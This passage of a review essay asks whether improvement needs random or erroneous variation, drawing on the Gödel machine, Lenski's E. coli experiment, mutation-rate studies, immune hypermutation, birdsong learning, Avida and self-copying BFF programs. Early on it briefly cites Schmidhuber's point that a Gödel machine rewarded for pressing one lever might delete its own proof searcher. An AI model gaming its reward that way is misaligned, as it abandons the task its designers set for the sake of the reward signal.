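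But the constant is typically far above 10^1000, according to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). A program of about 415 bytes is already long enough for 2ˡ to reach that size. Levin's search also assumes a quick way to check whether a program has solved the problem. This is reasonable for factoring a number, but not for learning how to live, where testing one way of behaving might take the learner's whole life.

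Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to use proofs instead of such tests. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, a formula for the utility it should maximise, and axioms describing its hardware, its code and what is known about its surroundings. While working on its task, it also runs a version of Levin's search to find a change to its code and a proof that making the change now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change, which may replace any part of the machine, including the proof search.

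Schmidhuber's optimality theorem shows that, in one sense, the machine will not settle for the first small improvement and so miss a better one. Before changing its code, the machine must prove that the change is better than leaving the code alone, which includes continuing to search. The proof must therefore show that making this change is better than waiting for any change the search might find later. But the guarantee assumes that the axioms are consistent, and in practice it is of little use unless they are also true of the real hardware and environment.

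Requiring proof also makes the Gödel machine impractical. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber points out that in some constructed environments it could never prove that any change would help. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find, and people seldom know enough about the world to write axioms that would yield useful proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system built on language models, tests its changes instead of proving that they help.

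Even a working Gödel machine might stop improving. Schmidhuber writes that if pressing the same lever forever earned the most reward, the machine might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

As thought experiments, Levin's search and the Gödel machine count against claim C and the idea that variation must be random, because they generate candidates without chance and don't rely on faulty copying. They count less against the weaker version of claim B, that variation must be blind. Levin's search works through its list blindly, much as a radar beam sweeps the sky. The Gödel machine never makes a change blindly, but its initial search for proofs is largely blind.

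### Random numbers from deterministic programs

Computer simulations of evolution normally get their "random" numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed formula that calculates each number from the previous one. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and take the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 1, it gives 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 and so on, and repeats after producing all 16 possible numbers. The Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, repeats only after 2^19937 − 1 steps.

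The number that starts a program's random number generator is called the seed. If nothing else in the program varies, such as the timing of parallel processes, the same seed produces the same mutations, survivors and result. A simulated population that keeps improving under a fixed seed therefore contradicts the claim that variation must be random, because the whole system is deterministic. A defender of the claim could point out that the seed itself often comes from a clock or physical noise, but it is a single short number, and experimenters routinely fix it so that they can repeat a run.

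Some fixed sequences don't work. The toy generator, for example, alternates between odd and even numbers. If an algorithm used it to draw one number for each bit of a 100-bit string and flipped the bit whenever the number was odd, it would flip the same 50 positions in every copy and never change the others. The sequence must be free of patterns that prevent the search from reaching good candidates, and using one that looks random is a convenient way to achieve this.

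All that survives of claim B is that variation must be blind when the searcher has no information about which change will help.

A system without true randomness can still be unpredictable. Fixing the seed lets people replay a run exactly, which helps them find out what went wrong, but in general they still have to run the program to learn what it will produce.

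## Experiments and measurements on living things

Biologists can raise or lower the rate of DNA copying errors and measure how fast a population improves. No experiment on living things compares evolution with error to evolution without it, because biologists can't make a cell's random events repeat exactly or build a cell that copies its DNA perfectly.

### Lenski's long-term experiment

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a common ancestor. Each day his laboratory moves 1% of every culture into fresh liquid with a small, fixed amount of glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. They don't exchange genes, so every inherited difference begins as a mutation. The laboratory also freezes samples of the bacteria to thaw later and grow in competition with their descendants. Fitness in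 these competitions is one competitor's growth rate divided by the other's.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that average fitness relative to the ancestor, w, closely followed this formula over 50,000 generations, where t is the number of generations:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

Fitness rises more and more slowly under this formula but has no ceiling. In the long run, each tenfold increase in the number of generations raises fitness by about 24%. A rival formula with a fitness ceiling of about 1.7 fitted the data less well.

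*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested both formulas on later generations, using more than 1,100 contests with bacteria from nine of the populations. The standard contest no longer worked for the other three, one of which had evolved to eat citrate, a chemical in the liquid that none of the other populations can use. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, all nine populations became fitter, by 5.1% on average. The formula without a ceiling had predicted 3.9%, and the one with a ceiling 1.3%.

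This experiment is probably the best evidence that copying errors and selection can sustain improvement for a long time, even in a constant environment. It doesn't rule out a ceiling, and growing faster on glucose is a narrow kind of improvement, but the bacteria's adaptation shows little sign of stopping. Good, McDonald and colleagues sequenced DNA from all 12 populations at 500-generation intervals and found beneficial mutations competing with each other throughout (*The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, 2017).

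Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski reported in 1997 that three of the 12 populations had become mutators by generation 10,000, meaning their mutation rates had risen about a hundredfold. In his lecture slides, Sniegowski (2017) dates these changes to generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500. Three more populations became mutators later. The cause was damage to the cells' machinery for preventing or repairing copying errors. Because these bacteria don't exchange genes, a gene that causes such damage can spread along with a beneficial mutation it happens to produce. Biologists call this hitchhiking.

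The mutators gained fitness faster, but far less than a hundred times faster. Lenski and colleagues tested nine populations, including three mutators, and all three were fitter than every one of the other six at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The probability of this ranking arising by chance at any one of those times is about 1.2%. But the spread of fitness among the nine populations implies that the mutators' average lead was less than 10%. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the mutators' fitness rose by an average of 5.9%, compared with 4.7% for the others.

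The least fit of the nine populations also had an unusual number of mutations, but these came from a mobile stretch of DNA that kept inserting itself in new places. This population was at least 4% less fit than any other at all three times, and it improved the least, by 2.5%. Lenski and colleagues conjecture that insertions tend to disable whole genes, which leaves fewer opportunities for fine adjustment than changes to single DNA letters do.

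Some mutators later became more accurate. In *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues traced one population whose mutation rate had risen about 150-fold. Two of its lineages then independently acquired mutations that cut the rate by 40–60%. According to the LTEE, the experiment's website, a partial repair may spread more easily than a complete one because halving a mutation rate that has risen hundredfold removes half the harm, but the cells still produce 50 times as many beneficial mutations as cells that return to the original rate.

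High error rates also cause damage that doesn't show up in growth on glucose. *Mutator genomes decay, despite sustained fitness gains* finds that the mutators' DNA deteriorated even as their fitness rose. Mutations that do no harm in Lenski's flasks may destroy abilities that the bacteria would need elsewhere.

### Bacteria with engineered error rates

The mutators in Lenski's experiment arose by themselves, so their populations may have differed from the others in more than mutation rate. In *Diminishing returns from mutation supply rate in asexual populations*, De Visser, Zeyl and colleagues (1999) instead set the mutation rate in advance and varied it, along with population size and how well adapted the bacteria were at the start. Adaptation did not speed up in proportion to the supply of mutations. A higher mutation rate made a clear difference only in populations that were small or already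 well adapted, where beneficial mutations are scarce.

In a large bacterial population with plenty of room to improve, several beneficial mutations usually arise in different cells at about the same time. If the bacteria don't exchange genes, they can't combine these mutations in one cell, so most of the mutations disappear when one lineage takes over. Biologists call this clonal interference. A higher mutation rate then mostly increases competition among beneficial mutations. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* notes that *E. coli* engineered to exchange genes and to mutate more often adapt faster than control populations. Exchanging genes produces new combinations from accurate copies, so some of the useful variation in such populations doesn't come directly from error.

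In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* (2018), Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues built four strains whose mutation rates covered a 139-fold range. They let eight populations of each strain evolve for about 3,000 generations and measured how much faster each population grew than its ancestor.

| Mutation rate | Growth advantage at start | Gain by generation 3,000 |
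|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| Large | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Extra large | 0.25 | 0.6 |

The first column of figures compares each strain's ancestor with a standard laboratory strain, and the gains are uncertain by about 0.2 either way. Gains rose with the mutation rate but fell at the highest one. The third strain started out much slower than the others, so it may simply have had more room to improve. Adding the two columns shows that the second strain ended up fastest. Most of the extra-large-rate populations that finished with low fitness had improved at first and then got worse. Populations of this strain evolved much lower mutation rates during the experiment.

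Longer experiments have not found a lasting advantage for mutators either. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment* (2021) describes *E. coli* with a 140-fold higher mutation rate that evolved in a nutrient broth for 900 days, in parallel with normal bacteria. The mutators ended up no fitter than the normal bacteria. The study's preprint reports that their mutation rates fell back towards normal during the experiment, which may explain the result. In a smaller experiment, *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli*, four populations without mismatch repair improved faster at first than four normal ones. After 800 generations, however, the difference was marginal, with growth having increased 2.45-fold in the populations without mismatch repair and 2.29-fold in the normal ones.

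In *Optimization of DNA polymerase mutation rates during bacterial evolution*, Loh, Salk and Loeb (2010) mixed 66 strains of *E. coli* with different error rates and let them compete. Each strain had a different version of DNA polymerase I, one of the enzymes that copy DNA. The strains that came to dominate had mutation rates roughly 10 to 50 times the normal rate, so neither the most accurate nor the least accurate strains won. But a short contest favours strains that gain an advantage quickly, and these results don't show that such a rate would last.

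More accurate copying can also make an organism worse off. Vignuzzi and colleagues (2006) found that a poliovirus variant that copied itself more accurately was weaker in mice, which they attributed to its lack of genetic variety. Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2018) found that the variant also copied itself more slowly, and that slow growth explained its weakness better than a shortage of mutations did. Many experiments of this kind have this problem, because a change that makes copying more accurate may also make it slower or require more resources.

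### The drift barrier

These experiments do not settle why organisms have the error rates they do. The biologist Michael Lynch proposed the drift-barrier hypothesis, that some error remains because selection is too weak to remove it, and he has worked out where selection becomes too weak.

Suppose each organism acquires U harmful mutations per generation, and a gene for more accurate copying reduces this by a fraction λ. If the species doesn't shuffle its genes, the advantage is about λU. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the population, because chance has more influence in small ones. The effective population size, N, is the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same influence, and it is usually far smaller than the actual number of organisms. Lynch (2016) calculates that chance overwhelms selection for greater accuracy once

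λU < 1/N

In a species with an effective population size of one million, selection can no longer reliably favour a gene that prevents 10% of harmful mutations once U, the average number of harmful mutations per genome per generation, falls below 0.00001.

Selection stops lowering the mutation rate sooner in species that reproduce sexually. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains that recombination quickly separates a gene that raises the mutation rate from most of the mutations it has caused, so selection against the gene reflects only about one generation's worth of harm.

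The hypothesis predicts higher mutation rates in species with smaller populations, and researchers broadly find this. *E. coli* makes about 2 errors per 10 billion DNA letters per generation. Humans make about 120, or around 70 new mutations in each child, but part of the difference arises because human cells divide many times between generations. *Moderate nucleotide diversity in the Atlantic herring* gives rates in between for two kinds of fish, 20 per 10 billion for herring and 35 for cichlids from Lake Malawi, which have smaller effective populations. But cichlids also live in warmer water, and warmth may increase mutation by speeding up metabolism. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) reports the same inverse relationship in 14 species for mutations that insert or delete DNA letters.

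The pattern is less clear among closely related species. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, a 2026 review, questions whether the drift barrier explains differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates, whose effective population sizes vary less. Population size is also hard to separate from other traits, because large animals tend to have small populations and long lives. A correlation between mutation rate and any one of these traits therefore can't show which of them matters. In *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems*, Baehr and Call (2026) calculate that coding genome size, body mass, generation time and temperature could together explain more than 90% of the variation in mutation rates.

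*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (2021) disputes that species have reached the barrier. It estimates how low selection could have pushed each species' mutation rate and compares this with the observed rate. Both rates below are in mutations per generation in the part of the genome where mutations matter, and the last column gives their ratio.

| Species | Effective population size | Observed rate | Estimated barrier | Ratio |
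|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 400 million | 0.00083 | 0.0000004 | 2,100 |
| Baker's yeast | 10 million | 0.0017 | 0.0000005 | 3,400 |
| Fruit fly | 1 million | 0.19 | 0.0015 | 130 |
| Thale cress (a small plant) | 400,000 | 0.29 | 0.0038 | 76 |

These results give both sides some support. The observed rate rises as the population shrinks, as Lynch predicts, but even the plant's rate is 76 times its estimated barrier. The same study found that deleting a single gene nearly halved the mutation rate in yeast, so greater accuracy seems easy to achieve. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (2022) similarly reports that bacteria that had lost a repair system and couldn't regain it soon evolved lower mutation rates by other means, which suggests that cells have a lot of unused capacity for accuracy.

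Organisms may keep making errors because accurate copying takes energy and time, not because errors help them adapt. Selection may favour copying that is fast and uses little energy, and tolerate the resulting errors. The estimated barriers also depend on uncertain assumptions about population size and how harmful mutations are. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* itself considers the drift barrier the best explanation so far for the differences across species. The comparison across species therefore provides little support for the idea that errors help organisms adapt, even if the drift barrier isn't the whole explanation.

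### Mutation under stress

If organisms benefit from making errors, we might expect them to make more when they badly need new traits. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues reported experiments with starving *E. coli* that could not digest lactose. When lactose was present, the bacteria seemed to acquire the mutations that would let them digest it, but not useless ones. This would have meant that variation in a cell could be guided toward useful traits. But in later experiments mutations also appeared in unrelated genes, which suggested that starvation only raised the error rate.

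Part of the mechanism is now well understood. Stressed bacteria rely more on error-prone polymerases, enzymes that can copy damaged DNA but make many mistakes. *Opposing effects of final population density and stress* reports that the mutation rate of *E. coli* falls as food becomes more plentiful, then rises at very high food levels. The researchers suspected that stress caused the rise, perhaps through competition in crowded cultures. When they removed either of two error-prone polymerases, the mutation rate kept falling even at very high food levels. Stress also damages DNA directly. *Oxidative stress drives mutagenesis through transcription-coupled repair in bacteria* (2023) identifies reactive forms of oxygen as the main internal source of the DNA damage that leads to mutation in bacteria, and reports that error-prone polymerases help fill the gaps that repair leaves.

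John Roth and Dan Andersson questioned the original lactose experiments. They argued that the bacteria could still digest a trace of lactose, so cells with extra copies of the faulty gene could grow, though slowly. More copies give more chances for one to mutate into a working gene, even if each copy mutates at the normal rate.

The second doubt is about why stress raises the error rate. A cell that can't finish copying its damaged DNA dies, so an enzyme that copies it inaccurately is still worth having. Lynch adds that cells use these enzymes only occasionally, so selection for their accuracy is weak. The drift-barrier hypothesis therefore predicts that they will make many errors. Some theorists argue instead that a badly adapted cell has less to lose from mutation, so selection could favour a mechanism that raises the rate only in such cells.

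Biologists now largely agree that some kinds of stress raise mutation rates, but they still disagree about whether selection favoured this increase because of the mutations it produces. Even if it did, the variation would be blind, because stress affects when mutations happen but the cell has no information about which ones would help.

### Controlled error in the immune system

Some organisms raise their own mutation rates. *Repeat-induced point mutation in Neurospora crassa causes the highest known mutation rate* is about a bread mould that finds repeated stretches of its own DNA and fills them with mutations. This disables genetic parasites that spread by copying themselves around the genome. The mould uses mutation to destroy these sequences, not to search for better ones.

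The human immune system uses it to search. Immune cells called B cells make antibodies, proteins that bind to microbes. When a B cell's antibody binds to a microbe, the cell can multiply and enter a cycle of mutation and selection, usually in a lymph node:

- An enzyme called AID chemically alters letters in the genes for the part of the antibody that binds to the microbe. Imperfect repair turns many of these alterations into mutations.
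- The altered B cells compete to capture pieces of the microbe and to get help from another kind of immune cell. Those whose antibodies bind best tend to win and divide again, while most of the others die.

This process, somatic hypermutation, causes about one mutation per 1,000 letters in each cell division, roughly a million times the normal rate. The two gene regions that matter most have about 350 letters each, so a cell acquires about 0.7 mutations in them per division. If the whole genome of six billion letters mutated at this rate, each division would cause about six million mutations, which no cell could survive. Over a few weeks, the cycle can produce antibodies that bind a hundred or more times as tightly as the original ones.

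People and mice born without AID can't improve their antibodies in this way. This is close to an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what is lost. The comparison is imperfect because AID is also needed to switch between classes of antibody, and losing that ability causes illness too. Still, it is better evidence that a biological process needs blind variation than anything in the bacterial experiments, because it shows what happens when the source of the variation is gone. The need is specific to this process, though, because the B cell has no way to calculate which change would make its antibody bind better.

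The immune system also limits the errors it makes. Merkenschlager and colleagues (2025), in *Regulated somatic hypermutation enhances antibody affinity maturation*, found that mouse B cells with the best antibodies divide more often but mutate less in each division. This protects good antibodies, since most random changes would make them worse. However, AID, the enzyme that causes these mutations, sometimes alters DNA outside the antibody genes, which contributes to some B cell cancers. B cells gain little from binding more tightly beyond a certain point, so the improvement isn't open-ended.

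### Variation in learned movements

Animals also improve during their lifetimes by practising. The candidates are then different attempts at the same action, such as a bird's renditions of its song. A young songbird starts by babbling and gradually learns to copy an adult's song. Much of the babbling's variability comes from a brain region called LMAN. When researchers temporarily silence LMAN in young zebra finches, the birds' songs immediately become more uniform.

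Adult birds repeat their songs almost exactly, but small differences remain. Tumer and Brainard (2007), in *Performance variability enables adaptive plasticity of 'crystallized' adult birdsong*, tested whether Bengalese finches could use these differences to learn. A computer measured the pitch of one syllable each time a bird sang it and played a burst of noise if the pitch fell on the wrong side of a threshold. The birds shifted the pitch of that syllable until they avoided most of the noise. If every rendition had been identical, the noise would have sounded every time or never, and the birds could not have learned which way to shift the pitch.

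Andalman and Fee (2009), in *A basal ganglia-forebrain circuit in the songbird biases motor output to avoid vocal errors*, used a similar procedure with zebra finches and then silenced LMAN. The pitch moved back towards where it had been before that day's training. The variation LMAN added, which was random at first, had therefore become biased within hours towards pitches that avoided the noise. Over the following day, the brain's main song pathway took over the change.

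LMAN's circuit can learn from variation produced elsewhere in the brain. Charlesworth, Warren and Brainard (2012) blocked the circuit's output while they trained Bengalese finches. The birds showed no improvement during training, but sang at the improved pitch as soon as the researchers removed the block. Silencing LMAN itself during training prevented learning, so earlier experiments that silenced it had removed part of the learning mechanism along with a source of variation.

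Wu, Miyamoto and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal structure of motor variability is dynamically regulated and predicts motor learning ability*, found that people learned faster if their arm movements had varied more before training in the direction relevant to the task. In one task, people learned to trace a curved path with only a score as feedback. In another, they learned to resist a robotic handle that pushed their arm sideways.

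He, Liang and colleagues (2016), in *The statistical determinants of the speed of motor learning*, challenged the idea that variability generally speeds up motor learning. In their models, variability could either speed up learning or slow it down, and they observed both effects in their own experiments. When they combined the results of many published studies, they found no overall relationship between variability and the speed of learning.

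Part of this disagreement may come from treating all variability as one thing. Van der Vliet and colleagues (2018) tested 69 people and used a model to separate variability in planning a movement from variability in carrying it out. People with more planning variability adapted faster, while people with more execution variability adapted more slowly. If these opposite effects often cancel out, that would explain why He and colleagues found no overall relationship.

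Even the positive correlation doesn't show that variability helps people learn. Someone whose plans drift from one attempt to the next needs to make large corrections to stay on target. If her plans are stable and her muscles are noisy, most of her errors are accidents, and correcting each one would make her less accurate. People who correct errors efficiently would therefore show the same correlation even if they learned nothing from their own variability.

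## Digital organisms and self-copying programs

A computer can copy a program perfectly, or with errors at a rate the experimenter chooses, and it can replay a run from the same seed. Researchers who evolve programs can therefore switch copying errors off and see what still happens, which biologists can't do with cells.

### Avida and the evolution of a complex function

*The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes Avida as the most widely used software for research on digital organisms. A digital organism in Avida is a short program with its own simulated processor. Some of its instructions copy the program, one instruction at a time, into a new region of memory. Each time an instruction is copied, Avida has a set probability of replacing it with a random one. The finished copy replaces another organism, so programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

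Organisms can also earn processor time by doing logic on strings of 32 bits. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) rewarded nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. Performing EQU made an organism run 32 times as fast, while the easiest functions doubled its speed. Avida has one logic instruction, NAND, and an organism must use it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions, and it couldn't copy itself.

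Fifty populations started from an organism that could copy itself but perform none of the functions, and 23 of them evolved EQU. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough, but the lines of descent took 51 to 721 steps, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent.

In one population, Lenski and colleagues examined every step in the lineage that led to EQU. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3% and may have spread only because they occurred alongside useful mutations. But step 110 destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome, and a mutation in one of their offspring produced EQU. When the researchers undid step 110 in the first organism that could perform EQU, it lost that ability.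 Of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, five had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU appeared, and in three of these EQU depended on it.

In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) compared populations in which harmful mutations could not occur with unrestricted populations. They used a method Lenski had described ten years earlier in *Digital Evolution*, in which the software tests each mutation before it happens, then allows or forbids it. They found that the unrestricted populations became fitter because some harmful mutations led to improvements that the restricted populations couldn't reach. On his blog, Covert adds that evolution stalls without these rare events, possibly for a very long time, and that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will matter.

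A process that accepts only immediate improvements can therefore get stuck. This limit comes from the selection rule, so it would hold however the candidates were produced. An algorithm that deliberately keeps inferior candidates in an archive could get past the same obstacles.

### Mutation rates that evolve

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, used Avida to test whether evolution settles on a good mutation rate. They first fixed the rate at 15 values, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, and ran 50 populations at each value for about 15,000 generations. Populations ended up fittest at about 4.6 mutations per genome. The genomes had 100 instructions, so at that rate fewer than one copy in 100 had no mutations.

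When offspring could inherit slightly higher or lower mutation rates than their parents, the rate settled far below the best fixed rate of 4.6, whether it started at 10 or at 0.001. Populations that started at 10 passed through the best rate but did not stay there. Each rewarded function doubled an organism's speed, so fitness gains can be measured in doublings. Populations gained about 48 doublings at the best fixed rate, 15 when the rate evolved down from 10, and only four when it started at 0.001.

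Selection favoured low mutation rates because harmful mutations reduce fitness immediately. Clune and colleagues put organisms with the mutation rate best for long-term adaptation in competition with organisms that were identical except that they never mutated. The non-mutating organisms drove the others extinct in all 50 contests, each time in fewer than 40 generations, even though they could not adapt any further.

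In a simpler version of Avida, researchers could control whether organisms had to cross a fitness valley, passing through less fit forms to reach fitter ones. With no valley or a narrow one, mutation rates evolved close to the best value. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell. Frequent mutation harms a lineage in every generation but benefits it only when a mutant reaches the far side. Once the rate starts to fall, crossings become rarer, which gives lineages with still lower rates more time to take over.

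The reduction principle predicts falling mutation rates in populations at equilibrium, but Clune's populations still had many rewarded functions to evolve. Selection lowered their mutation rates even while mutations were the only route to large improvements, which is a further reason to doubt that selection tunes mutation rates for long-term adaptation.

Avida shows that a population can build something complicated from copying errors, but it is poor evidence for claim C, that variation must come from error. A population that never mutates can't adapt in Avida because the software has no other source of new programs. The errors are also pseudorandom and, in one sense, deliberate, since the designers wrote a routine to produce them.

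### Self-copying programs without mutation

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, with no organisms at the start. The programs use a language called BFF, whose ten instructions move two pointers along the program, add or subtract 1 at a pointer, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or form loops. Most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing.

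In each round, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as a single 128-byte program, then separates the halves and returns them to the soup. Because a program's instructions and data occupy the same bytes, a running program can overwrite itself and its partner. Nothing in the system rewards any particular behaviour, but a program that happens to copy itself over its partner leaves two copies of itself in the soup.

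The researchers detected such takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed, since many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. With mutation at the usual rate of 0.024%, self-copying programs took over in about 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds. Faster mutation generally brought takeovers sooner, but takeovers were about as common with mutation switched off as at the usual rate. In another version, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, so only the starting programs were random, and about 50% of those runs ended in a takeover.

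The self-copying programs were probably not in the soup from the start. Only three of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs in which the researchers planted one working self-copying program.

Without mutation, the variation comes from the random starting bytes and from what programs do to each other. One program might copy a few bytes into the middle of its partner, and a third might later change one of those bytes by 1. The computer executes every instruction correctly, so if "error" means a fault in copying, these runs show that self-copying programs can arise without error. A defender of claim C could reply that a half-overwritten program is an imperfect copy that nobody intended. On that reading, almost any undesigned change counts as error, and the claim means little more than that the variation was blind.

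The 2024 paper concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) question whether such modification is an especially good way to find them. *BFF*, which shares two authors with the 2024 paper, uses a test that detects a self-copying program when it first appears, whether or not it later takes over. The test runs a program against random partners through five successive generations of copies, repeats this several times, and checks how many bytes end up the same. The table gives the average number of programs tested before the first one passed.

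| Where new programs came from | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs running in pairs | 5 million |
| Entirely new programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Entirely new programs, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Mutation of 1 byte in 100, all byte values equally likely | 440 million |
| Mutation of 1 byte in 100, bytes chosen as in the fourth row | 990,000 |

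The value 64 makes it easier for the two pointers to start exactly one program length apart, so that the copy lines up with the original.

Knierim and colleagues conclude that well-tuned random mutation is at least as good as interaction at finding self-copying programs, but the tuning matters a great deal. Mutation with all byte values equally likely needed almost 90 times as many programs as interaction. The researchers also tried mutation using the byte frequencies that BFF programs write shortly before a takeover. At a rate of one mutated byte in 100, this took 19 million programs, about four times as many as interaction. At that rate, mutation did better than interaction only when the researchers used their knowledge of the language to choose better odds, so it was random but partly guided.

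Mutation alone can't make a self-copying program take over, because a program can spread only by acting on other programs. The experiment also doesn't show that mutation is necessary, since mutation and interaction between programs each produce self-copying programs independently.

*Computational Life* also reports what happened after the first self-copying programs appeared. In soups that ran on a simulated Z80, a real processor design, programs that copied whole blocks of memory at once usually replaced an earlier kind of self-copying program. But those soups had mutation switched on. The runs without mutation show that self-copying can begin without random errors, but they leave open how far improvement would then continue.

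### Cellular automata that change their own rules

A cellular automaton is a simpler deterministic system, and there is a formal test of whether it keeps changing. It is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all update at once. In the elementary kind, a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A closed row of w cells has only 2ʷ possible states, so under a fixed rule it must start repeating within 2ʷ steps.

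Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, count a row as open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- Unbounded evolution: its states, or the rules it follows, go more than 2ʷ steps without repeating.
- Innovation: none of the 256 fixed rules could have produced its sequence of states from any starting point.

An isolated row with a fixed rule fails by definition, so the researchers paired one row, the organism, with a second row, the environment, which followed a fixed rule. At each step, their program counted how often each three-cell pattern appeared in the two rows. If a pattern appeared in the organism at least as often as in the environment, the organism's rule for that pattern flipped from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The organism's rule therefore depended on its own state, and no step was random.

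About 1% of the sampled runs met both conditions when both rows were seven cells wide, and about 5% did when the environment was about two and a half times as wide as the organism. When random flips changed the organism's rule instead, 0.0005% did, and the researchers found no successes with eight cells.

This comparison is not a fair test of randomness in general. Once all the cells in a closed row match, they stay matched under any rule, so the rows with randomly changing rules ended up switching between all 0s and all 1s. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that randomly changing the cells instead would avoid this.

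"Unbounded" is also weaker than it sounds, because the organism and its environment together form a finite deterministic system, which must eventually repeat. If each row has seven cells, there are 128 × 128 × 256 combinations of the two states and the organism's rule, so the system must repeat within about 4.2 million steps. The organism passes the test if it goes more than 128 steps without repeating. Any finite deterministic computer has the same kind of limit, though for a soup of eight million bytes it is too remote to matter.

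The innovation condition is easy to meet, since more than 99% of the larger systems met it. Neither condition tests for improvement, and the model has no rival candidates or selection. The model shows that a small system can outlast its expected repetition time without randomness. This helps separate novelty from randomness but provides little evidence about the claims about improvement.

### Copying errors among learners

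Copying errors can also introduce new behaviour when individuals learn from each other. In the social-learning tournament that Rendell and colleagues ran in 2010, contestants submitted 104 strategies for simulated individuals in a changing environment. In each round, an individual could learn a new behaviour by itself, observe others, or perform a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff. The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observing others.

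If everyone only observed others, and did so perfectly, no new behaviour could enter the population. But individuals sometimes misread what they saw and acquired a different behaviour. These errors kept supplying new behaviours to populations that rarely innovated, and the useful ones could spread because others mostly performed and copied behaviours that worked well.

Error was helpful in the tournament because it provided exploration without any individual having to use a round to explore. It was still replaceable, because the rules also let individuals innovate deliberately.

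### Why artificial evolution stalls

Most simulated evolution has plenty of mutation and still runs out of new things to produce. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, takes this as the main lesson of 60 years of research on digital organisms. Variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction are not enough, he argues, and most such systems soon settle into a state with no important innovations. He proposes five requirements:

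- Individuals must survive and reproduce reliably in their environment.
- The medium must allow a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions.
- Individuals must be able to produce offspring more complex than themselves.
- Mutations must often lead to other individuals that can survive and are at least about as fit.
- Something must keep pushing the population to change.

Reliability can conflict with variety. Von Neumann's automaton is easily disrupted by a neighbour. Avida and an earlier system, Tierra, protect each organism's memory from the others, which makes prolonged evolution possible but limits how organisms can interact. BFF programs have no such protection. *Computational Life* notes that a lone self-copying program has a 50% chance of being the second program in its pair, in which case the first may destroy it before it can spread.

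Mutation can't reach a program that is too far away without a pathway of intermediate steps. *Computational Life* also tested SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest self-copying program it reports in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, and the shortest in a modified version was 25 bytes. When such a program was planted, its copies often took over quickly, but none arose by itself in billions of executions, even though the programs were free to interact and mutate. In Avida, populations evolved easier functions on the way to EQU. Lenski and colleagues found that no particular one was essential. When they stopped rewarding one or two of them at a time, 34% of populations still evolved EQU, compared with 46% when they rewarded all nine functions. But complex functions evolved only if selection also favoured simpler ones to build on.

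The same experiment shows how the pressure to evolve new functions can run out. In the population that the researchers traced, the line of descent had acquired all nine functions by step 306 of 344. Mutations continued, but no logic function remained to earn more processor time. Clune and colleagues avoided this by rewarding 77 functions, more than any population evolved during a run, but a longer list only delays the point at which no new rewards remain.

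In nature, a species' surroundings keep changing partly because other species are evolving too. A host that evolves a defence against a parasite, for instance, changes which parasites do well. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* uses digital organisms to argue for the importance of this kind of pressure. Taylor likewise suggests that many artificial systems stall because their organisms affect each other too little.

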